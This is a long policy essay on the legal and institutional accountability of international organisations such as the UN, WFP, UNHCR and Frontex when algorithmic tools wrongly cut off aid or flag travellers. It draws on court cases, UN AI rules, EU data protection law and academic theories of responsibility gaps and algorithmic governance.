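Courts have much more influence when an organisation needs states to carry out its decisions. In 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaida, and the EU froze his assets. He had no way to see the evidence against him or to challenge the listing before an independent body. In 2008 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because it violated his rights to defend himself, to effective judicial review and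 to property. The court had no authority over the Security Council and reviewed only the EU's own regulation, but this was enough to threaten the sanctions, because a UN list has little effect if banks are free to ignore it.

In December 2009 the Council created the post of Ombudsperson, an independent official who gathers information on a listed person's request for removal and reports to the committee. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless every member of the committee agrees to keep it or the matter goes to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in 2012 after such a review. However, the Ombudsperson covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State, and the Council can still keep a name against the Ombudsperson's advice.

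When a border guard detains a traveller after a match in the UN's goTravel software, a national court can review the detention because a national authority carried it out. The traveller's position is therefore closer to Kadi's than to Mariam's. The agency that dropped Mariam could stop paying her without any government's help, so there was no government decision for a court to annul.

The traveller might also argue that the UN was responsible for helping the government. Under the 2011 articles, an organisation that aids a state's wrongful act is responsible if it knew the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful if the organisation had committed it. Knowledge would be difficult to prove, because the UN may know that a government jails its critics without knowing that it will use the software to catch a particular journalist at the airport. Even if the traveller could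 prove it, the UN would still have its immunity.

### Suing the supplier

The company has no immunity of its own under the 1946 Convention, so Mariam could try suing it in its home country. She would have to show that the company owed her a duty of care even though they had no contract, and that its carelessness caused her loss. If it handled her data from an office in the EU, data protection law might give her an easier claim. But a lawyer abroad would cost far more than $300, so the case would be realistic only if a charity paid for it or many refugees could sue together.

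She may also not know which company to sue. *AI in your supply chain*, a summary of research by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes AI products that several companies, linked by flows of data, develop, deploy and use between them. One firm may have matched the names, another built the model and a third hosted it.

Mariam may also struggle to get evidence, because the Convention makes documents that belong to the UN inviolable wherever they are. The company could argue that the documents showing how it merged the two women's records belong to the UN, so a judge can't order it to hand them over. The agency can usually pursue the company under their contract, but it has little reason to if nobody can make the agency pay Mariam.

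### Frontex has a court it cannot avoid

Frontex is an EU agency rather than a body set up by a separate treaty, and EU law allows people to sue it for damages in the EU's courts. Two December 2025 rulings show how much this matters, although neither involved an algorithm.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Joint return operations* (2025) summarises the case of a Syrian Kurdish family of six who reached Greece in October 2016 and said they wanted asylum. Days later, Greece and Frontex flew them to Türkiye, and they then fled to Iraq. A lower court, the General Court, rejected their claim against Frontex in 2023 because only member states can decide on asylum and returns.

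The higher court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025), disagreed. It held that Frontex must check that a written return decision exists for everyone on such a flight, though it doesn't have to judge whether the decision is right. Greece had sent only a list of people who had not applied for asylum, which did not show that anyone had ordered their return. Greece's liability for the flight does not rule out liability for Frontex.

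This reasoning could matter for ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation system. If Frontex confirmed a match with the wrong person, it could hardly argue that it was only providing technical support, since checking identity is its own task.

The other case concerned evidence. Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, said that Greek police had forced him and 21 others back to sea from the island of Samos in April 2020 while a Frontex aircraft flew overhead. The General Court dismissed his claim because he couldn't prove conclusively that he had been there. The Court of Justice of the European Union set this decision aside. *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025) explains that victims can rarely collect such proof, and that requiring it could give Frontex "de facto immunity". A detailed and consistent account can be enough as initial evidence, and the General Court must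 then obtain the relevant information from Frontex.

In *Frontex before the EU Courts* (2026), barrister Antje Kunst points out that the court did not reverse the burden of proof entirely, but that judges must treat a fact as proven if nobody rebuts the initial evidence. She thinks the family's prospects are relatively strong, but that Hamoudi may struggle to show that Frontex caused his harm. She also believes the era of Frontex's non-accountability is over. This seems premature, because the court sent both cases back without awarding damages. As of March 2026, Frontex had yet to be held liable for its involvement in pushbacks, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Restoring the Equality of Arms in Pushback Litigation* (2026).

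One case is closer to the systems that share alerts and data. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Action brought on 4 October 2024* (2024), an applicant known as FM argues that Frontex should have suspended or ended activities through which Libyan entities receive information. The case was still awaiting judgment in February 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Frontex Under Scrutiny* (2026).

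If Mariam's agency were subject to a rule like the one in Hamoudi's case, she could start her case with her payment history and a clear account of her family. The judges would then have to ask the agency for the merged record.

### Does a learning machine leave nobody to blame?

Some philosophers think that AI creates a gap in responsibility that better courts could not close. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it and can predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so its maker and operator may both fail to meet this condition. Matthias concluded that if society wants such machines, it has to accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm they do.

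Few of the systems that international institutions use fit this description. People fix the weights of a funding formula or the threshold of a drought policy, and the Lebanese aid formula does not change its own weights from one family to the next. Its designers could not predict which poor families it would miss, but they knew it would miss about 27 percent of them. Anyone who uses a tool with a known error rate is responsible for accepting that rate and for what happens to the people harmed by the errors.

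Matthias's argument is more convincing for a system that retrains itself or an AI agent that chooses its own steps. Even then, he describes a gap in blame, not necessarily in the duty to repair the harm. The 2011 articles require attribution and a breach, but not proof that an official foresaw a particular error. A society can also assign responsibility deliberately. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes closing such gaps by having people share responsibility for medical AI.

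In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decision that it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the result. Mariam's loss involves a donor that cut the budget, a data team that chose what to predict, a company that merged two records and an officer who signed the list.

When several parties share responsibility for a harm, lawmakers can let the victim claim full compensation from any of them. *Data processing* (2024), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns Marian Kočner. The EU police agency Europol extracted intimate messages from his phones for the Slovak authorities, and the messages later reached the Slovak press. He didn't have to prove whether Europol or Slovakia was behind the leak. Each was liable for the whole amount, and they could settle their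 shares afterwards. He had asked for €100,000 and got €2,000. The rule comes from the legislation on Europol and is an exception in EU law, but it shows that victims can be compensated even when they can't prove which party caused the harm.

A different problem arises when nobody has the job of preventing the error. In *Computer Says No*, Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) call this a "responsibility vacuum". The World Food Programme's auditors found a similar vacuum in the agency's food-tracking system. Making everyone jointly liable after the harm might encourage an organisation to give someone that job, but liability alone does not assign it.

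### Blame for the officer who signs

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, attention focused on the operators, although they had limited control over the automated systems.

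In Mariam's case, that person is the officer who signed the list. Adensamer and colleagues point out that staff usually remain responsible for decisions they make with an algorithm, even though they had no say in introducing it and may only partly understand it. They argue that people can be responsible in such a system only if they have the skills and knowledge to question its output. The officer could not have known about the other woman's record, so he did not meet this condition.

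An essay on AIhub adds that such workers also make the corrections that prevent most failures, while the AI gets the credit for being reliable. If the officer fixes 30 records a month but misses Mariam's, the agency may conclude that its model works well and that he does his job poorly.

UN immunity prevents Mariam from taking him to court, but his managers can still give him a bad appraisal or let his contract expire. He could therefore be the only person penalised, even though he has the least control over the model, and penalising him would not help Mariam. Elish's evidence comes from accidents with machines, so how often this happens in aid agencies is still unknown. The Polish clerks feared getting into trouble for changing profiles, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

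### What if a clerk had crossed out her name?

Suppose a clerk mixes up the two women on a paper list and crosses out Mariam's name. This example helps us separate the gaps in legal responsibility that algorithms create from those that already existed because of immunity.

| Obstacle | Clerk with a paper list | Supplier's model |
|---|---|---|
| The UN's immunity in national courts | The same | The same |
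| No clear legal right to the aid | The same | The same |
| Finding out why she lost it | The clerk may remember or have made a note | The officer may not know, and the company may keep its methods secret |
| Proving that the mistake cost her the money | Hard if the clerk used personal judgement | Possible, if the agency kept the model and the data |
| Number of people responsible | A few, probably in one office | Many, in several organisations |
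| Number of families affected | Probably one | Possibly every family with a common name |

The two obstacles most likely to defeat the refugee in court would exist without the model, so an agency that switched to paper lists would be no easier to sue. The cholera victims in Haiti faced the first obstacle in a case that involved no algorithm, even though they had far better evidence than most refugees could collect.

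The model makes it harder for Mariam to learn what happened. That matters even without a court, because most people who get their aid back do so by pointing out a mistake to the agency. Heilbrunn (2026), in *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, argues that responsibility remains under such systems, but acting is separated from understanding. In Mariam's case, the officer who can stop her payments doesn't know why she lost them, and the engineer who could find out doesn't know about her.

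The scale of the error is also new. Adensamer and colleagues distinguish "retail" bias, which comes from individuals' decisions, from "wholesale" bias, which affects everyone the same system assesses. The distinction also applies to mistakes. A faulty rule for matching names might cut off 800 families in one night. Once someone finds it, a single correction could restore all 800, whereas separate mistakes by 800 clerks would each have to be corrected. But if the agency treats Mariam's complaint as an isolated error and fixes only her record, the other 799 families will each have to discover the problem.

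## Do the institutions' own rules keep people in charge?

Mariam almost certainly can't take the agency to court, so its own rules largely determine whether anyone has to look at her case again. UN bodies have written many rules on AI and personal data in recent years, and most include a commitment to human oversight. But the rules differ in what counts as oversight, whom they bind and what Mariam can do if nobody follows them.

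### Which decisions "must not be ceded" to AI?

The broadest rules are in the *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination, which brings together the heads of the UN's organisations, endorsed them in September 2022. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, led the drafting with the Secretariat's technology office.

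Under one of the ten principles, on human autonomy and oversight, decisions that affect people's fundamental rights "must not be ceded" to AI systems as a rule, and people must be able to override a system or choose not to use it. Under another, agencies should tell people when AI has contributed to a decision about their rights or benefits, and give them access to the reasons.

An agency clearly cedes a decision if its payment system sends cash to the top 1,500 households on a ranked list that no one has looked at. It is less clear whether an officer who signs the list without changes has ceded the decision. The principles call for a meaningful opportunity for human decision-making but don't define "meaningful", a weakness Green also found in national policies.

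The principles also apply only to AI. The formula for Syrian refugees in Lebanon left field staff with no power to change a score, yet an agency could argue that a fixed formula isn't AI. The principles don't create a body to hear complaints, so each organisation has to implement them through its own policies.

In 2024 the board published a framework to help organisations write those policies. It has four levels of risk, named risk owners, and reviews at least every 24 months. A named owner would help with the problem of many hands, because someone would have had the job of checking how the supplier matched Mariam's name. But two years is a long time between reviews. In Kenya's camps, the agencies changed the ration rules several times within five months. Organisations also don't have to use the framework, which is a bigger weakness.

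### Asking the UN whether a machine decided

The UN Secretariat has a binding rule on personal data, which the Secretary-General issued in March 2024 as bulletin ST/SGB/2024/1. The United Nations' *Secretary-General’s Bulletins (SGBs)* now lists it as ST/SGB/2024/3. United Nations (2024) defines automated decision-making as making a decision by automated means "without review or intervention by a natural person".

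The bulletin doesn't define "review", so an officer who spends two seconds on each name has arguably reviewed the list, which would take the tool outside the definition. A stricter reading is possible, but the office that uses the tool is the first to interpret the term.

WFP and UNHCR have their own data protection policies, so the bulletin would help Mariam only if her payments came from an office of the Secretariat. If they did, she could go through these steps:

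1. She asks whether the Secretariat is processing data about her, and explains why she thinks so.
2. She asks whether a particular use of her data involved an automated decision that significantly affected her.
3. The "data steward", normally the head of the office concerned, decides whether to answer.
4. If the steward refuses, she has 30 days to ask for a review by a committee of UN staff.
5. The committee makes a recommendation, and the Under-Secretary-General in charge of management makes the final decision.

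At each step she has to show that her request is well founded, which is difficult when she knows only that her money stopped. The steward can also refuse on the grounds that answering would be too onerous with existing resources.

Even if the steward agrees to answer Mariam, the reply may not help her. If an officer glanced at the list before the payments stopped, the office could truthfully tell her there was no automated decision. The 2022 principles would entitle her to more, since they also cover decisions that AI merely informed, but she can't enforce them.

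Her best option under the bulletin is probably to ask for a copy of her data. She might discover from it that her record includes another woman's husband, and could then ask for a correction. The bulletin gives her no right to a new decision on her aid after the correction, but she would at least have something to show the field office.

The committee members are supposed to be independent and impartial, and they come from across the Secretariat. But the Secretary-General's chief of staff appoints them, and the Under-Secretary-General can reject their advice. If the final decision affects a staff member's employment, they may be able to challenge it in the UN's internal tribunals. Anyone else can use only the dispute procedures set out in a contract with the UN or in a separate rule. In Bovens's terms, Mariam has a forum, but it is part of the organisation whose conduct it judges.

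### Impact assessments and the Security Council

The bulletin is stronger on what an office must do before it uses a tool. The data steward must assess the risks and benefits whenever the office uses AI to process personal data, even if a person reviews every result. The steward must also do this for sensitive data, large amounts of personal data, and significant merging of datasets. An assessment could have helped Mariam more than any right to ask questions, because someone might have noticed the danger of matching people by name.

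The steward carries out the assessment, though, and then decides what to do about it. Consulting the Secretariat's chief data protection officer is optional. That officer can examine any use of data on their own initiative, and the Secretariat's internal auditors may check compliance "from time to time", but the bulletin doesn't require anyone to publish an assessment.

The steward must refuse a request if the General Assembly, the Security Council or one of their subsidiary bodies directly determines how the data are used, and the person can't ask the committee to review the refusal. This rule covers sanctions lists. There is a reasonable argument for it, since a Secretariat official has no authority to overrule member states. But it means a person on a sanctions list can't use the bulletin to find out whether software helped put them there. People on the al-Qaida and Islamic State list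 can at least go to the Ombudsperson.

A steward may refuse a request solely because it concerns the Secretariat's own work in support of sanctions bodies, but the committee can review the refusal.

The bulletin covers only data processed by the Secretariat or on its behalf. If a national unit runs goTravel for its own purposes, a traveller whom the software flags would probably have to complain to the same government that runs the watch list.

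### When is a score already a decision?

European Union law handles the problem of the nominal reviewer differently. In one case, SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave someone a poor score, and a bank refused the person a loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the details secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

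The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

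The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal counted as the only decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to explain because it hadn't made the decision. Mariam has the same problem with the officer who stopped her payments and the company that merged her record.

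| | UN Secretariat's bulletin | EU data protection law after SCHUFA |
|---|---|---|
| A person signs off on the score | Arguably no automated decision | Can still be one, if the outcome depends heavily on the score |
| Limits on automated decisions | An impact assessment if the effects are significant | Forbidden in principle, with exceptions for contracts, legislation and explicit consent |
| What the person can ask for | Whether there was an automated decision | Also the logic involved, and usually human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
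| Final word | An Under-Secretary-General | A court |

The EU test depends on what happens in practice. The Polish profiling software would probably have failed it, because clerks rarely changed a result though they always had the final say. The European officers who rejected most passenger hits were clearly not drawing strongly on the software's output.

The ruling concerned a score that one company produced and another used, so it is less clear how it applies when a single agency does both. It also doesn't set a limit on how often decisions can match the score before reliance on it becomes too strong, and the rate of matches would be a poor measure of careful review.

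EU data protection law doesn't settle Mariam's case either, because the UN's immunity would block a claim against the agency. But it does show that the UN bulletin's narrow definition was a choice, because EU judges rejected the same argument about who had really decided.

### Does the EU's AI Act apply to international organisations?

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has more detailed rules on oversight. It classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that authorities use to assess eligibility for public benefits, examine asylum applications or judge the risk a traveller poses. The maker must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The body that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

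The Act even requires that reviewers be able to stay aware of automation bias. This is better than just putting a person in the loop, but the evidence on reviewers suggests that knowing about a bias doesn't eliminate it.

The Act expressly exempts international organisations only when they use AI in police or judicial cooperation with the EU or its members, and only if they provide adequate safeguards for people's rights. This implies that lawmakers thought the Act might cover other uses, for example by an organisation based in the EU, as WFP is in Rome. Even so, WFP's immunity would make the rules very hard to enforce against it.

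The Act could help more through suppliers. A company that sells a high-risk system in the EU must build in the means of oversight, whoever the customer is, and an aid agency could ask for the same features in its contract. The agency may have to wait, however, because a provisional EU agreement of May 2026 would postpone binding obligations under the Act from August 2026 to December 2027 (Johari, 2026, *Deferring Accountability, Not Obligation*).

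### What have the agencies adopted?

Staff in aid organisations started using AI well before most employers had rules for it. *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,539 people in 144 countries and territories. Of these, 93 percent had used AI tools, but only 22 percent said their organisation had a formal AI policy. A follow-up in January 2026 had similar results. The percentages are shares of people, not organisations, and some respondents may not have known about a policy their organisation had.

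In its "AI Approach", a statement of its position and principles, UNHCR (2025) promises that people will remain "in command" and that staff will assess the risks of each tool at the planning stage. Several internal boards already review technology projects, but UNHCR planned to develop a full governance framework for AI later. In July 2026, it was still describing its safeguards in general terms, as rigorous internal standards and sustained human oversight (UNHCR, 2026).

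The approach makes one fairly specific commitment about decisions on refugee status, perhaps the most important UNHCR makes about anyone. UNHCR is developing a tool to find the causes of delays in these cases, and the approach says the tool is not meant to automate decisions on eligibility.

But UNHCR also wants AI to transcribe the interviews on which those decisions depend. It conducts 25,000 interviews a year, averaging three hours each, and estimates that automatic transcription could save up to 25,000 hours, or about an hour per interview. In Iraq, it is building a model for languages such as Sorani Kurdish, which have little training data. If the software drops the word "never" from "I never joined the militia", an officer with full authority could refuse a genuine refugee. UNHCR expects the transcripts to be more accurate than today's manual records, and they may well be. But a rule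 against automating the decision wouldn't prevent this kind of error, because it happens before the officer decides.

UNHCR staff also used an AI assistant called SHAPE to help draft the 2026–2029 strategy for the agency's whole operation in Bangladesh, which hosts the world's largest refugee camp. According to UNHCR, people double-checked all the data and outputs. An officer who worked there said the time saved was spent sitting with refugees and their hosts to test assumptions. If so, the tool may have increased human influence over the plan.

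WFP (2025) describes its AI strategy for 2025 to 2027 as the first of its kind in the UN. A strategy sets out an organisation's aims for AI, but staff also need more specific rules on what they may do. WFP's Inspector General reported in April 2026 that the agency was still establishing its AI frameworks, policies and practices at the time of the review.

The World Bank has had a binding privacy policy since 2021. It protects personal data whether or not a system uses AI, but it does not apply to IDA's funding formula, which scores countries rather than people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a private Swiss body with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, published an AI policy in 2024. The ICRC also has an independent commission for data protection complaints, so it has gone further than the UN Secretariat in separating the people who handle a complaint from the people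 it concerns.

The UN's most concrete AI rule covers images and sound. The Department of Peace Operations' *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) took effect in June 2026 and binds peacekeeping staff, including soldiers, consultants and interns. It bans realistic AI-generated images and voices, except in internal training materials. Anyone who wants to use an AI-generated cartoon about violence must get approval from the head of the mission or department and explain why a real image won't do. If it is unclear whether a use is allowed, staff may not go ahead.

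The procedure doesn't cover AI tools that analyse data or draft text. Other rules do, including the bulletin, but their prohibitions are less clear. A mission therefore has firmer instructions about an AI drawing of a protest than about a model that predicts where the next protest will turn violent. Pictures may be easier to regulate because people can look at one and agree on whether it could pass for real.

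### Audits, and tools that someone stopped

Auditors have begun to check whether agencies follow their own rules, with mixed results. At WFP, the Inspector General's team found that most of the important data platforms had clear owners. But WFP still needed to carry out privacy risk assessments for SCOPE, the platform that holds recipients' records, and to finish its guidance on which uses of personal data count as high-risk. Some systems also lacked proper authorisation to operate.

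A review drawing on audits of nine country offices found that some had built data protection into their procedures, while others had done nothing. Audits of how offices select recipients found that the offices kept limited records of the risk of leaving people out. Offices in several countries, including Haiti and Yemen, had large backlogs of complaints. Auditors need those records and complaints to find out how many families like Mariam's lost aid by mistake.

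The auditors can't cover every office. By the end of 2025, 18 of WFP's country offices had gone more than ten years without an internal audit.

The Inspector General found WFP's AI governance broadly in line with that of other UN bodies, but behind the private sector in formal structures. The Joint Inspection Unit is the only independent external body that can inspect the whole UN system, according to Digital Watch's *Joint Inspection Unit*. Its 2026 programme includes a review of how UN organisations govern and oversee digital transformation, UN Today reports. The unit can recommend changes but can't order an agency to switch off a tool, and its recommendations can take years to have an effect. After the unit reviewed UNAIDS in 2019, the agency's board set up a working group, and a new external oversight committee followed in 2022.

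There is no well-documented case in which the 2022 principles or the bulletin led a UN body to stop an AI tool or reverse a decision about a person. The rules may keep bad tools from being used in the first place, or few people may know how to complain. The public can't easily tell which, because the bulletin doesn't require the Secretariat to publish its impact assessments or the outcomes of requests.

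Decisions have changed for other reasons. Malawi got its drought payment after political pressure and a field study. Many families in Mauritania and Rwanda moved to a higher category of need through ordinary appeals, which don't depend on whether the original mistake came from AI.

The EU has a clearer example of an outside body stopping an institution's work. In 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, temporarily banned the EU's asylum support office from producing reports based on social media monitoring, because the work lacked a proper legal basis. Although the case was about surveillance rather than automated decisions, it is relevant because the supervisor didn't need the office's consent. No equivalent body has that power over WFP or UNHCR.

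### The case for flexible rules

Institutions have good reasons to avoid detailed rules. UNHCR says AI is changing quickly and wants to keep adapting its safeguards. The UN endorsed its principles in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Detailed rules written then might have covered facial recognition at length but not an assistant that helps draft a country strategy.

The organisations also differ in size and in the work they do. A rule strict enough for refugee status decisions would be far too strict for software that processes invoices. A small agency may not have the staff to run the same procedure as WFP, and compliance uses money that could otherwise be spent on food.

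Strict human review in an emergency can delay aid until people go hungry or even die. WFP had only days to start paying 23,434 households when the 2020 flood threatened Bangladesh. If an officer had needed 15 minutes to assess each household, the work would have taken about 5,900 hours, or more than 730 working days. It made more sense for people to choose the lists and the trigger carefully beforehand, and then let the payments go out.

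These are strong arguments against requiring the same kind of review everywhere, but much weaker arguments for making the rules optional. The peacekeeping procedure is binding, but it is scheduled for review after one year, so it can be changed as the technology changes. Agencies could likewise vary how they review decisions but always be required to tell people that a model ranked them.

The UN's rules often give this flexibility to the office that wants to use the tool. The data steward decides whether a risk is acceptable and whether Mariam's question deserves an answer. Most stewards may do this conscientiously, but they have budgets to protect, and outsiders are unlikely to check their work.

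Binding rules would do little for the people registered in SCOPE unless WFP also had staff to carry out the risk assessments. WFP's Inspector General describes its privacy office as reactive and short of resources, and says that country offices have little contact with it.

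## Is this a structural change in global governance?

Rules about human oversight are based on the assumption that officials still make decisions much as they did before, with some new tools. Several scholars of international law think algorithms are changing decision-making more deeply than that. If they are right, an agency could follow every rule about reviewers and impact assessments and still leave most of the problem unaddressed.

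A change is structural if it has a lasting effect on who holds authority, on what grounds, or under what checks. Doing the same work faster isn't a structural change. Mobile payments in Bangladesh got cash to families before a flood, but WFP still chose the families. The change would be structural if the payment company could decide which families qualified and WFP couldn't overrule it.

### From arguing over rules to finding patterns

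Gordon (2023), in *International Institutions and Information Technologies*, bases his conclusion partly on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's distinction between primary rules, which set out what people must or may do, and secondary rules, which govern how people make, change or challenge the primary ones. For example, "Families with a disabled member get aid" would be a primary rule, and "the Board must approve any change to the criteria" would be a secondary one.

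Gordon's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Law restrains an institution only if people can step back from a rule, argue about it and change it.
2. International institutions increasingly work through feedback loops. They watch a flow of data, respond to whatever patterns appear, and adjust the response, sometimes redefining the problem as they go.
3. A loop that keeps adjusting itself leaves no separate moment for stepping back.
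4. Disputes over rules therefore give way to pattern recognition and optimisation (the search for whatever scores best on some measure), and the legal checks on institutions weaken.

A system could treat a drop in phone use as a sign that a household needs food, send the household money, track the results, and switch to a different sign the following week. No one would have adopted a rule about phone use, so no one could propose repealing it.

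Gordon's main example, however, is a change among the World Bank's lawyers that had little to do with phones or AI. Under a general counsel named Leroy, they moved from asking whether the Bank's rules prohibited something to weighing and managing its risks. The Bank was also investing in data analysis at the time, but the new habits came from management. Gordon traces such habits to the American military's research on logistics in the Second World War, and describes the transformation as "arguably subtle" and decades in the making.

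Few of the algorithms in use fit Gordon's second premise. IDA's funding formula and the Lebanese aid formula stay fixed until people change them, and the EU's top court has barred self-adjusting systems from passenger screening. Gordon also relies on the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who says the most complex algorithmic regulation has a fixed but reprogrammable overall goal. Somebody has to do the reprogramming, so there is still a secondary rule about who may do it, though perhaps an unwritten one that the public never sees.

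He also worries, as do the writer Evgeny Morozov and the political theorist David Chandler, that systems responding to effects may leave causes alone and so preserve the existing order. A hunger alert could bring food to the same district every year without anyone asking why its farmers lost their land. This concern is reasonable, but emergency aid has always had the same fault, since donors who wait for pictures of a famine are also responding to effects.

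Gordon also criticises the older legal practice. He points out that rule-of-law programmes have often accompanied colonial violence, and he doubts that reviving them would be an adequate answer.

### Pulse Lab Jakarta and the politics of prototypes

Johns, an international lawyer, sees a change in how institutions try things out. Her *From Planning to Prototypes* (2019) compares Indonesia's national planning ministry with Pulse Lab Jakarta, part of a UN initiative set up to use big data and AI. A planner surveys a place, writes a plan and carries it out, whereas the lab made quick mock-ups of policy tools, showed them to users and kept revising them. Her follow-up article draws on about 46 interviews and written exchanges with 38 people from 18 organisations, governments and firms.

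Her argument can also be put as premises and a conclusion:

1. Planners claim authority because they have studied a problem and can give reasons for their plan.
2. An institution that works by prototype releases a rough tool, built on whatever data it can get, and improves it as people use it.
3. People accept such a tool because it is timely, available and easy to use, and nobody has to make a reasoned case that it is right.
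4. The grounds of authority therefore change, and it does less good to point out that the data are biased or incomplete, because the makers already admit that and are asking for feedback.

In Johns's account, states and international organisations absorbed decades of complaints about top-down planning and remained about as powerful as before. By the definition above, what she describes would be a structural change in the grounds of authority and the checks on it, but not in who holds it.

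The third premise looks doubtful for at least one system. UNEP's methane alerts are timely and easy to use, but governments and companies ignore most of them. Convenience evidently isn't enough to give a tool authority over people who would rather not act.

*Is This the Rhizome?* (Van Den Meerssche and Gordon, 2022) introduces a set of responses to Johns, two of which suggest a less sharp break. Deval Desai and Andrew Lang found that Pulse Lab Jakarta mixed old and new methods. Its projects on access to banking used interactive maps and targeted social media, but built on existing definitions and measurements of "financial inclusion". Leiter and Petersmann studied a hackathon held before the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow. A winning prototype still has to work in many places, and making it do so brings back the standardisation and control associated with planning. Prototyping may therefore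 be more an early phase of a project than a new way of governing.

Johns herself sees a forerunner of governing by prototype in the UN sanctions of the late twentieth century, which officials kept adjusting in response to criticism. If she is right, institutions were governing this way before they had much digital data.

### Interfaces, and whether the examples are typical

Johns's book *#Help* (2023) moves on to interfaces, the points where people and digital systems exchange information in a standard form. One of her examples is MIND, a UN tool for natural disasters that layers satellite images, social media posts, news and Wikipedia entries. An interface governs in a modest way by accepting some kinds of input and excluding others, as an aid form does when it has no field for money from relatives.

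*Digital Humanitarianism* (Ravn and Johns, 2024), an interview, lists changes in who does humanitarian work, how, when and where. Data scientists and technology companies now take part, staff use automated tools, attention shifts towards the present moment, and data centres become places where aid work happens. The interview also describes a growing tendency to judge governments by their data. A state with poor records on its own territory and population may look incompetent, and other states could use this to justify intervening by force. That would be a very large change, since a state's standing would depend partly on its databases. But this tendency is an inference, and showing that poor data had made a difference would require evidence from actual interventions.

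Johns calls the spread of digital tools "a very patchy phenomenon", while the law review article *Data Injustice in Global Justice* describes data-driven governance as the norm across international institutions. Both could be true if nearly every institution uses data for something but few have handed over important decisions. The UN's own inventories fit this reading, since they list hundreds of AI projects, hardly any of which decide a person's case.

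Two reviewers of *#Help* think its evidence doesn't fully support its thesis. Wong (2024), reviewing it in an international law journal, objects that the chapter on populations relies largely on MIND, and that the existence of a tool doesn't show that it has displaced work on the ground. In her view, data may be on the rise without being dominant.

*Unfinished Critique and the Duality of Humanitarian Digital Technologies* (Fast, 2026) reviews the book alongside Mirca Madianou's *Technocolonialism* and Kristin Bergtora Sandvik's *Humanitarian Extractivism*. Madianou argues that digital systems reinforce colonial inequalities, and Sandvik argues that aid agencies extract data from the people they serve. Fast finds the analyses convincing but notes that the same examples recur. HungerMap LIVE appears in two of the books, and WFP's SCOPE platform and Palantir partnership appear in all three.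 These are large systems run by rich agencies, and the authors chose them mostly for their flaws.

Fast offers some contrary cases. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, many health workers had no phone credit or stable internet connection. Their missing reports led to counts of "no cases", which slowed the response. Agencies also used a text-messaging platform to detect false rumours about Ebola and answer them by text and radio. A fair sample would include cases like these, along with the many pilots that staff quietly dropped, and would probably show a less dramatic change. The large systems would still matter most because they reach so many people.

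### Who decides which ocean data exist?

*Global Governance by Data* (Johns, Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche, 2026) brings together work on the data systems behind borders, supply chains, asylum and the environment. One chapter is about Argo, an international network of floats that drift with the currents, sink and rise, and send ocean measurements by satellite. An earlier version of the chapter, *Sensoring the Oceans* (Fisher, Kingsbury and Streinz, 2024), argues that whoever builds and runs a data system has regulatory power, even if no treaty gave it to them. They decide what gets measured, where and when, and this shapes how scientists and institutions understand a problem and what they can do about it.

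Argo illustrates the first premise. Thirty countries contribute, but in 2022 three of them (the United States, France and Canada) deployed 80 percent of the floats that measure ocean chemistry and biology. The Atlantic is oversampled, while the Indian, Pacific and Southern Oceans are undersampled. One of Argo's founders explained that covering the whole globe meant setting floats aside for regions that were no government's top priority.

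There is also nobody in charge. The steering team reaches "rough consensus" at informal meetings, without votes. When a working group concluded that better light sensors would help distinguish types of plankton, it could only recommend them to programmes that could afford them. Anyone can download the data for free.

Argo gives scientists and funding agencies influence over ocean policy that member states never voted to give them. But the countries with the most say are mostly the ones that had it before Argo, and Fisher and colleagues trace this imbalance partly to investments that colonial powers and trading nations made in oceanography long ago. Fisher and colleagues don't want a stronger central authority to fix it, because they think too much coordination could stop a network like Argo from developing in useful directions that nobody planned.

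*Infrastructural Ordering* (2026) extends the argument from public science to private companies. It treats the operators of certain systems, such as Starlink's satellites and the leading AI models, as actors in global governance because others must rely on them to act. WFP's reliance on Palantir is a small example. But others can depend on a company without it having authority over them. For example, a company that supplies all of a city's water has a strong position when its contract comes up for renewal, but no vote on the city council.

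### Decisions that people cannot follow

The philosopher John Danaher approaches the matter through legitimacy. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) he uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in public decisions. Put simply, he argues:

1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in it and understand its grounds.
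2. Some algorithms reach results on grounds too complex for people to follow.
3. Institutions will want to use them anyway, because the results may be better.
4. Reliance on such algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy even when it improves the decisions.

The third premise makes this uncomfortable because Danaher is worried about good algorithms, which are harder to object to than bad ones. He considers resisting such systems and adapting to them, but is not confident that either would work.

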